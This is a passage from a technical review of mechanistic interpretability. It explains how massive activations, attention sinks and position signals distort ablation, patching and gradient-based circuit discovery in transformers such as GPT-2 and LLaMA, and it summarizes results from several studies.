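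Ablating the block that erases the spike should have a much smaller effect in such a test. The logits for the next name come from the last token, and that token's final scale does not include a spike at the first token. The difference could reach the last token only through the few attention layers after the erasing block. Two blocks that write values of similar size could therefore receive very different scores because one acts early and the other late.

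### Training models with and without spikes

The deletions show that some trained models depend on their spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether models need to develop spikes in the first place. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-style baseline on 100 billion tokens, then trained variants from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. For each model they measured perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which a single position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

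| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention layers in place of MLP blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
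| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The changes to normalization are the clearest evidence that spikes and sinks can be controlled separately. The baseline normalizes only the input to each block, so a block can add a very large value to the stream. When the output was also normalized, which limits what a block can add, the spikes became much smaller, but the sink ratio hardly changed and perplexity did not get worse. The bounded function, DynamicTanh, has no shared divisor, and the model that used it had small spikes and even more sinks.

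Normalization therefore usually links spikes and sinks, but a model can form sinks without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the two normally occur together because of common design choices, and that training can suppress either one without harming language modeling. When they reduced the size of the attention heads from 128 to 8, the sink ratio fell to 4.1% and the largest activation fell to 291, but perplexity worsened to 11.3.

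The evidence that sinks can be removed while spikes remain is weaker. It comes mainly from models that received no training signal at early positions, such as the one in the last row. That model's largest activation was ten times the baseline's, and its sink ratio was much lower. But the sink ratio was measured on 64-token texts, which contain none of the positions the model learned to predict. The per-head gate, which can switch a head off directly, removed most sinks but also most spikes.

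Equal perplexity does not guarantee equal ability either. In experiments by Owen and colleagues, DynamicTanh reduced the largest activation of a one-billion-parameter model from 1,416 to 47, while average benchmark accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.9%. This loss is tiny compared with the collapse after deletion. As with the sequence labelers in the previous section, ablation and retraining lead to different conclusions, because a model can learn to work without large spikes, but LLaMA2-7B has already learned to depend on them.

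### Other shared coordinates and the gap in the evidence

Outlier features also recur across inputs, but unlike spikes, they are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens rather than enormous values at one or two. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none coincided with a spike coordinate. They also cite earlier studies in which zeroing a few unusually large LayerNorm weights severely damaged GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. One such weight in LLaMA2-13B acts on coordinate 2100, which carries a spike. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small set of experts, the alternative MLP blocks that such a model chooses between, that play a pivotal role in the model's computation.

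None of the spike and super-weight experiments described here tested circuit discovery. The deletion experiments in language models measured perplexity, benchmark accuracy or internal statistics, and the video study measured block outputs and video quality. Li and Subramani did ablate circuits, using both zeros and the average output at each token position as replacements. The average would preserve most of a first-token spike, so losing the spike could explain a difference between the two methods' results, but so could other causes.

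The risk probably varies between models. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the spikes in GPT-2, perplexity changed by less than 1% on all three text collections they used, so this problem probably had little effect on the GPT-2 circuits in the earlier sections. A circuit found by zero-ablating early MLP blocks in LLaMA-2-7B or Mistral-7B is more suspect.

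## Attention sinks and the fixed budget of attention

A massive activation at the first token also affects how later heads divide their attention. Each head's attention weights sum to one across the tokens it can attend to, so weight removed from one token must go to others. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, so an ablation that reduces that weight can change how much they copy from other tokens.

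### Where unused weight goes

For one head at one position, let *a*ⱼ be the score of token *j* and *v*ⱼ its value, the vector that the head would copy from it. The softmax function turns scores into weights *s*ⱼ, and the head outputs the weighted sum *o*:

*s*ⱼ = exp(*a*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ)

*o* = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

A head that attends to earlier copies of the current word has to put its attention weight somewhere even when there is no earlier copy. If some token, called an attention sink, always has a high score and a value close to zero, the head can put its weight there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom et al., 2026) describes the heads that use this token heavily as "dumping grounds" for surplus attention.

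Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention weight to a sink with a value of zero and 0.2 to a content token with value *v*. Its output is 0.2*v*. If an ablation removes the sink from the tokens the head can attend to, softmax raises the content token's weight to 0.2/0.2 = 1, and the output becomes *v*. The output is now five times as large, although the content token has not changed.

Removing a sink with weight *s* multiplies a head's content output by 1/(1 − *s*). The factor is 2 for a head with half its weight on the sink and 20 for a head with 95% there, so the output grows most in the heads that were contributing least. A change in the normalization scale, by contrast, multiplies everything a later component reads at one position by the same factor.

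An ablation can have a similar effect without removing the token. Lowering the sink's score by 2 in the example reduces its weight from 0.8 to 0.35, so the content weight more than triples, from 0.2 to 0.65. Setting only the sink's value to zero does not affect the weights and changes the output very little.

In general, removing token *j* changes the head's output by

Δ*o* = *s*ⱼ/(1 − *s*ⱼ) · (*o* − *v*ⱼ)

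For the sink in the example, the change is 4 × 0.2*v* = 0.8*v*. The change is large when the token had a large attention weight and its value was unlike the head's overall output.

Sinks are common enough for this to matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues classified the attention heads of five Pythia models by where they attend at the prediction position in a copying task. Sink heads made up 35% of the heads in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 67% in the largest (1.4 billion).

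### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Researchers need to know what produces a sink to predict which ablations will disturb it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to three interacting parts: a bias in the queries, the position signal after the first MLP block has transformed it, and the weights that produce the keys.

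Let *x*ᵢ be the vector at the position that attends and *x*ⱼ the vector at the token it attends to. GPT-2 computes the query as *x*ᵢ*W*_q + *b*_q and the key as *x*ⱼ*W*_k + *b*_k, where *b*_q and *b*_k are learned constants. Apart from a fixed scaling, the score is their dot product, which has four terms:

(*x*ᵢ*W*_q)·(*x*ⱼ*W*_k) + (*x*ᵢ*W*_q)·*b*_k + *b*_q·(*x*ⱼ*W*_k) + *b*_q·*b*_k

The second and fourth terms are the same for every token *j*, so they cancel in the softmax. The third depends only on the token receiving attention, so it adds the same amount to that token's score from every later position. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this term is conspicuously large for the first token across heads in most of the deeper layers.

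The advantage starts with the position encoding. GPT-2 adds a learned vector *p*ᵢ to the embedding of the token at position *i*, and the first MLP block then transforms the sum. Ran-Milo and colleagues approximate the resulting position signal as MLP(*p*ᵢ) + *p*ᵢ. At the first position, coordinates 138, 378 and 447 of this signal are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The query bias, when the key weights map it back into the residual stream's coordinates, is also unusually large in these three, so its product with the position signal is large in many heads.

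They tested the account on 300 short texts, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code and cut to 40 tokens each. They measured the average attention weight that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position, across all heads in layers 4 to 11 of the 12-layer model. This average would be 0.034 if every head spread its weight evenly.

| Intervention | Weight on first position | Share of baseline |
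|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Swap the raw position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Swap their transformed position signals | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Skip all MLP blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Zero the query bias in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
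| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100.0% |

The attention sink in GPT-2 depends on the first token's position, not its identity. Erasing the token's identity doesn't change the sink, but replacing its position vector with the second position's nearly eliminates it. Removing every position vector leaves slightly more of the sink than this replacement does, perhaps because the first token is still the only one that can't attend to any other token.

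The two swaps exchange equal amounts of position signal between positions 1 and 2 in the output of the first MLP block. Swapping the raw signal has almost no effect, whereas swapping the transformed signal moves the sink away from the first position. Later layers must therefore respond to the transformed version of the position vector that the MLP block produces.

Skipping the MLP blocks halves the sink, as the account predicts. Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped every block because later ones process the position signal in a similar but weaker way. This also removes everything else the blocks compute, so it is the least specific of the tests, and its result would be poor evidence on its own.

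The last three interventions test how the signal reaches the attention scores. Zeroing random coordinates does nothing, so only the three extreme ones matter. But 45% of the sink remains without the query bias, and 65% remains without the key weights for those three coordinates. Replacing the first position vector removes nearly all of it, so the position signal probably also reaches the scores by a route the account leaves out. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge secondary contributors they have not identified.

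Replacing that one vector raises the average weight on all other tokens from 0.437 to 0.983, a factor of 2.2. A researcher who zero-ablated the first MLP block while looking for the Mary circuit would delete the transformed signal and could shift much of the same weight onto other tokens. The experiments measured only attention, so we can't infer from them how much this would harm the model's predictions. The harm may be fairly small in GPT-2, since its perplexity hardly changed when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations.

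Sinks must form differently in other models, many of which have no query bias. Researchers have also found sinks in transformers without MLP blocks and in transformers without position encodings. Keeping the query bias and the first position vector intact might protect the sink in GPT-2, but it wouldn't necessarily do so in another architecture.

### Removing the token or removing the heads

Removing the sink token can badly harm a model. In experiments by Barbero and colleagues, models trained with a special beginning-of-sequence token performed substantially worse without it. Sok and colleagues cite these experiments and test whether models also need the heads that attend to that token.

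One study gave each head a sink score, the average weight it places on the first token, and ablated heads one at a time in three models. Removing a high-scoring head almost never changed accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. The early layers of Llama-3.1-8B were an exception, since their heads had high sink scores but removing them occasionally lowered accuracy.

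Next they removed many high-scoring heads at once by zeroing the weights those heads use to write to the residual stream. They left the first and last layers alone and did not retrain or rescale anything. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems whose answers the model has to write out.

| Model | Pruning ratio, multiple choice | Multiple choice, before → after | GSM8K at a ratio of 12.5%, before → after |
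|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |

The small losses on multiple choice depend at least partly on which heads are pruned. At the same ratio, two standard pruning criteria reduced Gemma-3-4B to 54.3% and 59.4%.

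These results are compatible with the harm from removing the token. A head with weight *s* on a zero-valued sink writes (1 − *s*)*v*. Pruning the head deletes that output, whereas removing the token increases it to *v*, a change of *sv*. With 95% of the weight on the sink, pruning changes the output by 0.05*v* and removing the token changes it by 0.95*v*, 19 times as much. Pruning also affects only the chosen heads, while removing the token disturbs every head that used it, including those the task needs. If the sink's value isn't exactly zero, all of these heads also lose a constant that later layers may rely on.

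The GSM8K results suggest that sink heads may not be useless on every task. Sok and colleagues calculated the sink scores on MMLU, and a head that puts its attention weight on the first token there may attend to something important in an arithmetic problem. Alternatively, small errors may build up over a long written answer. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Pruning also raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary text from 7.71 to 20.55. A small ablation effect on one kind of input is therefore weak evidence that a sink head does nothing on another.

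### Sink edges in a discovered circuit

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how much sink heads contribute to circuits found by ACDC. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They counted a head as a sink head if, at the point of prediction, it gave more than 30% of its attention to the first token and had no other pattern of comparable strength. They removed all the sink heads' edges from each circuit and compared the result with removing the same number of random edges.

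| Model | Accuracy of whole circuit | Without sink edges | Without as many random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 89.9% | 22.4% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.0% | 76.7% | 3.4% |

In both models the sink edges matter, but much less than an equal number of other edges. The loss is 67.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 19.3 in the larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative pathways, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and memory limits prevented the researchers from testing the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

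They think that sink edges probably suppress competing attention signals rather than carry the target word. The experiment doesn't settle this, partly because a head with 30% of its weight on the first token can have up to 70% elsewhere. The method of removing edges also matters, because circuits were this accurate only when they replaced missing edges with values from a corrupted prompt that differs from the original in just the five repeated words. Everything at the first token is therefore identical in the two prompts, and the sink stays in place. The test measures what sink heads contribute in response to the repetition, not what would happen if they lost the sink.

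Sink heads also seem to make circuits less reproducible. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC with words from four frequency ranges, plus a control with a natural mix, and repeated each run three times. The odds that a sink head appeared in all five conditions were 0.10 to 0.38 times those of other heads. Sink heads were overrepresented among the edges that appeared in only one condition, and only 1% to 2% of those edges appeared in all three repetitions. Finding a sink head in a single ACDC circuit is therefore weak evidence that the task specifically requires it.

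### When two tokens cover for each other

Removing a sink can make other tokens look more influential than they were, but the same redistribution of attention can also hide a token's influence. Δ*o* is zero when the removed token's value equals the head's output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair.

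In their example, three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Ablating the score of either the first or the second token moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Ablating both scores moves all the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. This could happen to head 9.9 if a sentence mentioned Mary twice and the head split its attention between the two mentions.

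If the same head also has a sink, the remaining mention compensates less fully for the removed one. With weights of 0.4 on each of the two mentions and 0.2 on a zero-valued sink, removing one mention reduces the output from 0.8 to 0.67, because some of the released weight goes to the sink.

Gradient methods have the same problem. Let *z* be the logit of interest and let *g*ₖ = ∂*z*/∂*s*ₖ be its sensitivity to the weight on token *k*. Raising the score *a*ⱼ increases the weight on token *j* and reduces every other weight:

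∂*s*ⱼ/∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ(1 − *s*ⱼ), and ∂*s*ₖ/∂*a*ⱼ = −*s*ₖ*s*ⱼ for *k* ≠ *j*

The chain rule adds up the effects through all the weights:

∂*z*/∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ[(1 − *s*ⱼ)*g*ⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ *s*ₖ*g*ₖ]

Because the weights sum to one, 1 − *s*ⱼ equals the sum of all the other weights. Substituting that sum gives

∂*z*/∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

Each term in the sum contains a weight and a difference in sensitivity. The difference is zero for the two mentions of Mary, because both have the same value, and the weight is close to zero for every other token. All the terms therefore nearly vanish, even though *g*ⱼ may be large. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the sensitivity to the first weight is 1, but the gradient for its score is 0.495 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005.

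Some components help the head find its target by writing to the query or the keys. Attribution patching multiplies their contribution by this tiny gradient and so ranks them as unimportant. This does not happen to components that supply the copied value, because their gradient goes through the attention weights without passing through the softmax.

Edin and colleagues looked for the pattern among the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and all such tokens had nearly equal sensitivities. Every input contained cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

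### A correction and its uncertain target

GIM, the method Edin and colleagues propose, recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, dividing the scores by a number *T*, here 2, before turning them into weights. The model's output does not change. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, which gives more weight to tokens with different values and so enlarges the terms that had nearly vanished. Weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The expression for the gradient then gives 0.031 instead of 0.005, before any division by *T*.

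GIM also freezes the normalization scale and halves the gradient where two signals are multiplied, much as RelP does. The halving corrects double counting. For example, if an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give a query of 12 and by 5 to give a key of 15, the product of the query and key is 180. Setting the input to zero reduces that product by 180, but the ordinary gradient-based estimate is a reduction of 360.

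GIM scored higher than the other gradient methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. The main score averages the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers, across many circuit sizes. Over four models and several tasks, GIM averaged 2.13, the best version of integrated gradients 1.56, plain attribution patching 0.93 and random circuits 0.27. Patching each edge individually takes too much compute for most of the benchmark. On the name task, it scored slightly higher than GIM in GPT-2 (2.30 vs. 2.24) but much lower in Qwen-2.5 (1.21 vs. 2.02).

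Scores above 1 mean that the circuits outperformed the full model. This can happen when they leave out components that oppose the right answer, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit behaves like the model. On the benchmark's other measure, which is how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, GIM was only comparable to integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones.

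The temperature step is also not the main source of the improvement. Edin and colleagues removed each of GIM's three changes in turn, though only for the related task of scoring input tokens. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, a measure of how much the answer depends on the highest-ranked tokens fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the temperature step, to 0.37 without frozen normalization and to 0.09 without the halving. The order varied between models and datasets, but removing the temperature step usually did the least harm and sometimes improved the results. Attention self-repair appears to be common, but correcting for it adds little to the other two changes in most of these tests.

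Edin and colleagues also doubt whether a joint effect is always the right quantity to estimate. Suppose an early component strengthens only the key of the first "Mary". Without that component, the head would attend to the second mention and copy the same name, so the component's individual effect is close to zero. The joint effect would overstate the effect of removing it. But a component that writes to the query can change the scores of both mentions at once, in which case the joint effect is the relevant one.

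Which case applies depends on the component, the prompt and the size of the change. The number of paths from an early component to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth, so it is hard to work out which scores will move together. GIM treats all the interacting scores as always moving together, an assumption that Edin and colleagues call naive. The choice also depends on what the circuit is for. A list of components that would each change the answer if removed alone should omit a redundant component, but an explanation of how the model finds the name should probably include it.

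### Changing the model to reduce sinks

Researchers can also change the model so that heads rely less on a sink. One proposal adds a constant to the softmax denominator, which lets all of a head's weights approach zero. The constant affects the content weights in the same way as a zero-valued sink with a fixed score, so it would do explicitly what the first token does now. Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed most sinks with a per-head gate, but they did not compare circuits, so it remains open whether gating makes circuits smaller.

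*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the sink without training, by letting the first token attend to the whole prompt in a single layer so that it carries information about the input. This reduced the sink's dominance and moved attention towards content tokens. In the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 78.6% with the same prompting. The change could make circuit discovery harder, because edges from the first token would no longer carry a nearly constant signal and researchers would have to work out what information they hold.

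There is direct evidence of smaller circuits from sparse attention training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo after adding a gate to every possible connection between two tokens in every head. The gate *A*ᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1, and the head's output becomes

*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

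The gate acts after the softmax, so a closed gate discards weight instead of passing it to another token. In the earlier example, closing the connection to the sink would leave the content weight at 0.2. A head can therefore stay inactive by closing all its gates, without needing a sink. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a chosen limit.

The fine-tuned GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections open, so most of its heads read nothing at most positions. Its target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. OLMo kept 0.44% of its connections open, with a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original.

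Draye and colleagues then ranked components by activation patching and counted how many it took to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When copying a sequence of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the training and 9 afterwards. Across tasks that included choosing a name and naming a larger number, the sparse models needed between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads and between 5.4 and 97 times fewer edges. In attribution graphs for GPT-2, explaining 90% of a connection between two features took 3.4 times fewer heads on average.

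The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in edges, because closing more than 99% of the connections necessarily leaves fewer edges to find. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of weaker sinks from that of removing all the other connections. As with the models without LayerNorm, a circuit in a fine-tuned model may differ from the one in the original.

Sparse training does not fully remove the shared budget either. The softmax still normalizes over every token, including those behind closed gates, so an ablation that changes the score of a token behind a closed gate can rescale all the open connections in that head. That token would not appear among the head's active edges.

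## Position signals and averages across positions

The remaining kind of shared state is the position signal, which heads throughout a model rely on. Because of it, researchers have to choose whether to average, patch and score a component separately at each position or across all positions, and this choice is easy to overlook.

### How a transformer represents order

GPT-2 adds its learned position vectors to the residual stream at the start, so every later component can read or overwrite them. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) studied BERT and RoBERTa, which read text in both directions. It found that a token's position could be decoded almost perfectly from their lowest three layers and less well from higher layers. A RoBERTa model trained without position vectors treated its input as an unordered bag of words.

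An ablation can damage the position signal for many heads at once. For example, ablating GPT-2's first MLP block removes the transformed position signal that the attention sink depends on.

LLaMA models use rotary encoding instead, which adds nothing to the stream. Each head rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. If *R*ᵢ is the rotation for position *i*, the score between a query *q* at position *i* and a key *k* at position *j* is, apart from a fixed scaling,

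(*R*ᵢ*q*) · (*R*ⱼ*k*) = *q* · (*R*ⱼ₋ᵢ*k*)

With rotary encoding, the attention score for a given query and key depends on position only through the distance between the tokens. Ablating an earlier component can't remove the rotations, because they are part of the attention operation, but it can change the vectors that later heads rotate. It can also delete position information that an early head has computed and written to the residual stream. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) zeroed the heads of transformers with rotary encoding one at a time, on a task that required knowing positions. Zeroing one particular head in the first layer made accuracy collapse, while zeroing any other head changed little. Such a head would probably look essential to every task that uses the information it supplies.

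Models can also infer order from the fact that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies how GPT-2 small turns a phrase like "The Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". Swapping the position vectors of the first and third words' initials hardly changed where head 8.11, the most important letter-copying head, attended. Later tokens generally give less attention to the first token, which can also serve as a position signal. Also swapping the two initials' attention to the first token in selected heads made head 8.11 attend most to the third initial when it should have copied the first. An ablation that disturbs an attention sink may therefore corrupt position information even if it leaves the position vectors alone.

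### An average that is right nowhere

If each word is one token, a head that writes only the number of the current position would produce the same output for the prompts "Mary and John left" and "Anna and Paul left". That output would contain no information about the names.

| | First name | "and" | Second name | "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average at each position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
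| Average over all positions | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Replacing the head's output with its average at each position changes nothing, so the head correctly appears to play no part in telling Mary from Anna. Replacing it with the average over all positions gives the wrong value at every position. A later head that uses a 1 to find the first name then fails, and the ablated head wrongly appears to process names.

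*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates the underlying problem in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head has a direct connection to the input, from which it uses only position information. This information is the same for every input, so resample ablation preserves it and the circuit doesn't need to include the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Ablating with an average over all positions would presumably have the same effect as zero ablation here.

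Earlier researchers tested three automated discovery methods on this model using resample ablation, but compared the results with a reference circuit defined by zero ablation, and the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both the tests and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the reference circuit perfectly. They conclude that the researcher has to decide whether working out the position is part of the task.

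*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) deliberately averages over all positions when ablating groups of heads involved in induction, and describes this as the stricter test for an ability that depends on position. This test is stricter, but the damage combines the loss of position information with the loss of whatever else the heads carried. Comparing the heads with random sets from the same layers does not separate the two losses, since the random sets may contain few heads that supply position.

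Position-specific averages have their own problem when prompts differ in length. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that if only the longest prompt reaches the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation, and the ablation removes nothing. The paper therefore uses a single learned replacement constant for all positions from the end of the shortest prompt onwards. Li and Subramani use position-specific averages but switch to the average over all positions beyond their longest corrupted input, so the problem with averaging across positions can return at the end of a long prompt.

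Even in sentences of equal length, the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences from the same template and choosing names, places and objects that are one token long. Their averages therefore preserve a token's grammatical role as well as its position, so comparing them with all-position averages would not show whether a component supplies information about role or position.

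### Patches that land on the wrong token

Activation patching has a similar problem when the two prompts differ in length. Suppose a researcher patches activations from "Yesterday Alice thanked Bob" into "Mary thanked John", matching them by position.

| Position | Prompt being patched | Source of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | Yesterday |
| 2 | thanked | Alice |
| 3 | John | thanked |
| 4 | – | Bob |

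Information about "Yesterday" replaces information about Mary, and information about a verb replaces information about John. A large change in the output would show only that the model depends on information about names at those positions.

Matching by role aligns the words but not necessarily their positions. In GPT-2, moving Alice's residual stream from position 2 to position 1 also moves the position 2 embedding, so two tokens carry the signal for position 2 and none carries the signal for position 1. With rotary encoding, later heads rotate the moved vector according to its new position, which avoids this error, but copying an already rotated key would carry over the old position.

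Researchers often avoid misaligned positions by discarding prompts. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, limits its patching to replaced and misspelled words because deleting words or adding distractors changes the number of tokens. It also excludes any remaining pairs of unequal length. This keeps the patches aligned but leaves the mechanism for handling missing or extra words untested.

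The harm from a misaligned patch depends on how a component represents position. In the circuit for the Mary sentence, S-Inhibition Heads reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to John, partly by indicating where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. When they used sentences in which Mary and John had swapped places, the difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favored "John".

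The heads evidently do not depend on absolute position. They may represent the distance between the two mentions, or something like "the second name in the sentence", which *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* calls an emergent positional embedding. A difference in length can therefore be harmless for one component, while a difference in word order reverses the answer.

### Scores that cancel or pile up

Ignoring position can also hide an important component. Edge attribution patching, introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), uses gradients to score every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. Researchers commonly sum each edge's scores over all positions before ranking, as in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024).

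*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two ways this can go wrong. The table uses the paper's numbers, with three edges in each case.

| Case | Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| Overestimation | A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
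| | C | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the first case, edge A has by far the largest effects but ranks last because they have opposite signs and cancel when averaged. In the second, it has the largest effect at any single position but ranks below edges whose effects are smaller but present at both positions.

The ranking of GPT-2 small's edges on the Mary-and-John task depends on how scores are combined across positions. Compared with summing absolute scores, summing signed scores changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, and taking each edge's largest score at any position changed 17.5%. Using the same ranking method on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9% and 3.6%, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement.

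This shows that the choice matters, but the signed sum is still right for some purposes. If a researcher removes edge A at both positions together, the signed sum correctly predicts a net effect of about zero. However, a sum near zero does not mean that the edge has no effect at either position.

Adding up scores across positions also merges a component's effects at those positions. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, builds a graph and then merges each feature's copies at different positions. This shrinks the graph about 12-fold for image targets and 6-fold for text targets. The merged node no longer shows where the feature acts, so the method keeps a separate map of where it was active.

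### Giving each position its own edges

In position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), Haklay and colleagues give each component a separate node at every token position. They use the ordinary gradient estimate to score edges between components at the same position. PEAP also needs edges for the information that attention moves between positions, which the ordinary method does not score separately.

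Consider a head that reads "Mary" from the last position of the sentence. PEAP replaces the value at "Mary" with its value from the counterfactual prompt, leaves everything else in the head unchanged, and recomputes the head's output. If *z* is the original output, *z*′ the new one and *L* the logit difference, the edge's score is

(*z*′ − *z*) · ∂*L*/∂*z*

It then does the same for the key at "Mary", and for the query at the last position as it applies to "Mary" alone. Because PEAP recomputes the softmax, a nearly saturated attention weight does not shrink these scores in the way Edin and colleagues described. But the scores for edges leading into the keys and queries still rely on the ordinary gradient, and if Mary were mentioned twice, replacing one key at a time would still let the other mention compensate.

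To build the circuit, PEAP starts from the logits at the last position. It repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit so far, then removes any nodes that have no path back to the input.

Haklay and colleagues first tested PEAP on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 41. These prompts all have the same length and structure. PEAP's circuits matched the faithfulness of position-agnostic ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this gain comes from how circuits are defined, because a position-agnostic circuit must include an edge at every position to use it at one.

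### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

Averaging scores at position 5 isn't meaningful when the fifth token plays different roles in different prompts. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide every prompt into the same ordered list of labeled spans, called a dataset schema. In the war example, "war" and "Black Plague" could both fill the span "subject", although "Black Plague" has more tokens. Their hand-written schema for the Mary sentence has nine spans, including one for "Mary", one for each mention of "John" and one for "to the store,".

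The method scores edges between tokens, sums the scores of all token-level edges that connect the same two spans, and averages these sums over prompts. To test the circuit, it expands each chosen edge into all the matching token-level edges. Scores can therefore still cancel within a span, and a circuit that needs one token of a span has to include the others.

The researchers also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write schemas. They gave Claude three groups of five prompts, and it wrote a schema for each group and combined the three into one. It then assigned the tokens of every prompt to spans. In one version, they also gave Claude a mask marking the tokens with the most influence on the studied model, as estimated from gradients, and instructed it to give those tokens their own spans.

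With the mask, Claude separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human schema did, instead of putting all four in one span as it did without the mask. Small circuits also became more faithful.

The full comparison covered the year task, the Mary-and-John task and a test of gender bias in matching pronouns to professions, with each task run on GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B or both. Faithfulness here meant how often the circuit's top token matched the full model's. On every task, circuits that distinguished positions reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that didn't, and schemas made with the mask did about as well as those made by people.

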